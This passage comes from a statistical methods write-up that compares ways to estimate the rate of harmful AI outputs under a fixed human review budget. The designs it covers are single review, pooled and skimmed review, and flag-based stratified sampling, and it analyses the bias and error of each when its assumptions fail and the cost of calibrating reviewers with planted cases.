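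(1/0.6) × (0.9994/50) × √(0.0296/(142 × 0.9704)) = 0.049 percentage points,

or 49%, provided that the auditor knows the sensitivity.

**Flagged sampling.** A machine flag marks 1% of outputs and catches 80% of the harmful ones. About 8% of flagged outputs are therefore harmful, compared with 0.0202% of the rest. People read n₁ flagged and n₂ unflagged outputs one at a time, 2,057 in all, and the auditor weights each group by its share of the log. The standard error is

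√(0.01² × 0.08 × 0.92/n₁ + 0.99² × 0.000202 × 0.9998/n₂).

Splitting the reviews equally between flagged and unflagged outputs gives a standard error of 45%. The best split lowers it to 37%. It assigns reviews to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. This product is 0.0027 for the flagged group and 0.0141 for the unflagged group, so 16% of the reviews, or 333, go to flagged outputs.

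| Design | Outputs read | Harmful outputs or positive pools found, on average | Chance of finding none | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single review | 2,057 | 2.1 | 13% | 70% |
| Fully read pools | 2,350 | 2.3 | 10% | 66% |
| Skimmed pools | 7,100 | 4.2 | 1% | 49% |
| Flagged sampling, equal split | 2,057 | 82 | About 0 | 45% |
| Flagged sampling, best split | 2,057 | 27 | About 0 | 37% |

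As in the Pinterest example, the equal split finds more harmful outputs than the best split but gives a less precise estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied the same choice for common failures by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, splitting them equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave 2.46 points, close to the best possible 2.41. But in the invented audit, proportional sampling would assign only 21 reviews to flagged outputs, and the error would be 67%.

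The auditor has to choose the split without knowing the harm rate in either group, and a small pilot can badly mislead the auditor. A pilot of 20 unflagged outputs would find no harm 99.6% of the time. The verdicts would then all be the same, so the formula would assign that group no further reviews. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that the equivalent rule for two-group experiments has unbounded worst-case error at any finite pilot size.

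Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, measured how much a poor split increases error by replaying an audit of a classifier for online comments. With 2,000 labels, a split based on a small pilot had about 16 times the squared error of the best split, while an equal split had 1.2 times the best split's error. Their own method, which reconsiders the split after every label and treats a group's apparent lack of variation as uncertain, had 1.08 times the best split's error. A developer without past data should therefore split the reviews equally or use a method of this kind.

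By Choi and colleagues' formula, counting the flags and correcting the count, as with an imperfect AI judge, would take about 15 times as many human labels as single review for the same precision. Even on common failures, correcting a judge saved labels in their tests for only six of 56 model-judge pairings on text questions, and for none of the 56 on questions with images.

### When the assumptions fail

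The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the bias and then the total error, both as a share of the true harm rate. Total error is √(bias² + standard error²). For comparison, an auditor who read nothing and always reported a harm rate of zero would have a total error of 100%.

| What changes | Single review | Fully read pools | Skimmed pools | Flagged, equal split | Flagged, best split |
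| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0, 70% | 0, 66% | 0, 49% | 0, 45% | 0, 37% |
| Skimmers notice 40% of harm, not 60% | Unchanged | Unchanged | −33%, 52% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| False alarms on 0.1% of harmless outputs | +100%, 140% | +100%, 137% | +167%, 185% | +100%, 147% | +100%, 130% |
| Harms in clusters of three, sampled together | 0, 121% | −67%, 77% | −48%, 59% | 0, 77% | 0, 64% |
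| True rate is 2% | 0, 15% | 0, 19% | 0, 13% | 0, 10% | 0, 8% |
| True rate is 0.01% | 0, 220% | 0, 207% | 0, 153% | 0, 141% | 0, 117% |

If skimmers notice 40% of harmful outputs but the auditor still divides by 0.6, the average estimate is 0.067%, which is 33% too low. The total error barely changes because the estimates also vary less. This is misleading, because ten times as many hours would cut the standard error from 40% to 13% but leave the bias at 33%.

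A poor flag makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as Dobi and colleagues found with weaker risk scores. If the flag caught 40% of harmful outputs instead of 80%, the error of flagged sampling with 333 and 1,724 reviews would rise from 37% to 60%. If it caught none, the error would be 76%, slightly higher than with single review.

**False alarms.** A false alarm rate of 0.1% on single outputs adds about as many false findings as there are real ones, so the estimate is about double the true rate. With skimmed pools, the estimate is 2.7 times the true rate because the auditor divides the false alarms by 0.6 along with the real findings. This assumes each harmless output has its own chance of a false alarm, which is the less favourable of the two patterns in the malaria example.

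False alarms also matter at higher rates. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring and evaluation* calculates how many people a disease survey must test to decide whether prevalence is above or below 2%. With five sites and 80% sensitivity, raising specificity from 98% to 99.9% cut the number from about 1,300 people per site to 400.

Rechecking every finding in this audit would take less than a quarter of an hour, since single review would produce about four findings and skimmed pools about 11.

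**Clusters.** Suppose harmful outputs come in threes, such as three replies in one conversation, and the auditor samples whole conversations and keeps each in one pool. Single review remains unbiased, but its 2,057 outputs contain only 0.69 clusters on average, and half of all audits find nothing. In fully read pools, three harmful outputs produce one yes, so the estimate is a third of the true rate. The bias is smaller for skimmed pools because a reviewer with three independent chances notices at least one harmful output 94% of the time. For flagged sampling, the table assumes the flag marks all three outputs in a cluster or none.

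Drawing outputs individually from the whole log returns every figure in this row to its value in the first row. Shuffling outputs after drawing whole conversations removes the bias from the pooled designs but leaves standard errors of about 111% for fully read pools and 72% for skimmed ones. An auditor who must sample in blocks has to account for the blocks when calculating the interval. *PoolTestR* (2020), which describes software for pooled surveys, reports tests in which only the methods that accounted for the sampling sites consistently gave intervals containing the true rate.

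**At a harm rate of 2%,** fully read pools now do worse than single review, because 64% of them are positive and many contain more than one harmful output. Recording the number of harmful outputs in each pool would reduce the error from 19% to 14%.

The figures for flagged sampling assume that the flag still catches 80% of harmful outputs and marks the same share of harmless ones as before, so it now marks 2.5% of the log.

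**At a harm rate of 0.01%,** every design has a total error above 100%, so none gives a useful estimate and an upper bound is more informative. Reviewers find no harmful outputs in 81% of single-review audits, and the rule of three then puts the harm rate below 0.15%. For fully read pools, the bound is 0.13%. With skimmed pools, reviewers find nothing in 65% of audits, and the bound is then 0.07%, or 0.11% if they notice only 40% of harmful outputs. Flagged sampling gives the weakest bound, 0.17% from its 1,724 unflagged outputs alone.

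### Subtracting the hours for calibration

The comparison so far assumes that careful reviewers miss nothing and that the auditor knows how much skimmers miss. Suppose instead that careful reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs, skimmers still notice 60%, and the auditor measures both rates by planting confirmed harmful outputs. Eleven planted outputs are enough to measure the careful reviewers' rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. Measuring the skimmers' rate that precisely would take 67 seeded pools and 19 of the 40 hours. The error in the final estimate is lowest with 17 seeded pools and 125 ordinary ones.

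| Design | Planted outputs | Hours to review them | Final standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single review | 11 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Fully read pools | 11 | 9.2 | 80% |
| Skimmed pools | 17 | 4.8 | 56% |
| Flagged sampling, equal split | 11 | 0.2 | 48% |
| Flagged sampling, best split | 11 | 0.2 | 40% |

Calibration removes the small advantage of fully read pools over single review, because each test of the reviewers takes 50 minutes with a pool and 70 seconds with a single output. Even with only three seeded pools, which are too few for a reliable calibration, fully read pools would have an error of 74%, the same as single review.

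These hours don't include finding the harmful outputs to plant. Choi and colleagues also leave this work out of their comparison, and say so. At a harm rate of 0.1%, finding 17 harmful outputs by reading random ones would take about 330 hours, eight times the budget. Reading flagged outputs would supply 17 in about four hours, but those might be easier to notice than the harmful outputs the flag misses. A developer with such a flag would also do better to use it for sampling.

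At a harm rate of 0.1%, flagged sampling is therefore the best of the four designs if the flag catches more than about half of the harmful outputs. Without such a flag, skimmed pools are best, but only for a developer who already has a representative set of confirmed harmful outputs. For a developer with neither, single review is the best choice, though its estimate will be rough.

At a 2% harm rate, single review also beats skimmed pools. Sampling error is small at that rate, so uncertainty about the skimmers' sensitivity matters more. The best skimming plan, with 50 seeded pools and 92 ordinary ones, has an error of 19%, compared with 17% for single review with 89 planted outputs.

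### Skimming only the unflagged outputs

A developer with a good flag can also combine designs, reading flagged outputs one at a time and skimming the rest in pools. The best way to divide the 40 hours is to spend about 8.7 hours on 447 flagged outputs and 31.1 hours on 111 pools of 50 unflagged outputs. If the auditor knows the skimmers' sensitivity and careful reviewers miss nothing, the standard error is 28%, compared with 37% for flagged sampling alone.

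The combined design's estimate also depends less on the skimmers' sensitivity, because the outputs they read contain only a fifth of the harm. If they notice 40% of that harm instead of 60%, the estimate is about 7% too low, compared with 33% when they skim everything. Ten seeded pools would be enough to check the skimmers, and would raise the standard error only to 29%.

Every finding made by skimming needs a second reading. If skimming raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless outputs, the 111 pools would contain, on average, five or six false findings and 0.7 real ones, and each would add 0.03 percentage points to the estimate.

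The planted outputs should be harmful ones that the flag missed. Only about one unflagged output in 5,000 is harmful, so finding ten by reading at random would take more than 900 hours. They would have to come from users' complaints or past incidents. Such cases are probably more blatant than most, which could make the measured sensitivity too high, but in this audit even overstating it by half would lower the estimate by only about 7%.
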